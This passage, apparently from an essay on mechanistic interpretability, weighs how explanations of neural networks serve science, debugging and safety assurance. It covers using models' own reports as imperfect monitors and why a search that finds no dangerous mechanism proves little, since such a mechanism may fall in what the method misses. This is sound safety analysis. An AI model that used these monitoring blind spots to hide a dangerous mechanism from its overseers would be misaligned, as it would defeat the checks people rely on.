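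By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, even an accurate report isn't a valid mechanistic explanation, because it doesn't trace the steps that led to the output. Investigators can still use it, like a witness statement, to decide where to look. Yogesh suspects that these reports will fail both as explanations and as safety tools, but the first failure wouldn't imply the second. A monitor can be useful without explaining anything, as long as people know how often it is wrong.

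### Science, debugging and safety

A scientist who wants to know how networks work should judge explanations by the realist standard and use the explanatory virtues to choose between rival accounts. An explanation should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output, and make correct predictions about networks that weren't used to devise it. It doesn't need to beat a simpler method at a practical task.

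Someone debugging a model can accept much less. An explanation is good enough for that purpose if it leads to a fix that also works on new examples, even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. The developer should first try rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini.

Safety assurance is the hardest purpose for an explanation to serve, because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. A compact proof provides the right kind of evidence because it can cover every input, but so far this has worked only for very small networks and simple tasks. Nanda took a more modest view in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided developers combine interpretability with other methods.

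On the simplest reading, that means catching 81% of the occasions when a model uses a concept. If a dangerous concept is among the 10% that the method never picks up, checking more transcripts won't help. A search that finds nothing should therefore count for little unless the same method has reliably found similar mechanisms that other people planted, and even then it can't replace testing how the model behaves. Good evidence of a dangerous mechanism, though, can be enough for developers to delay a release.
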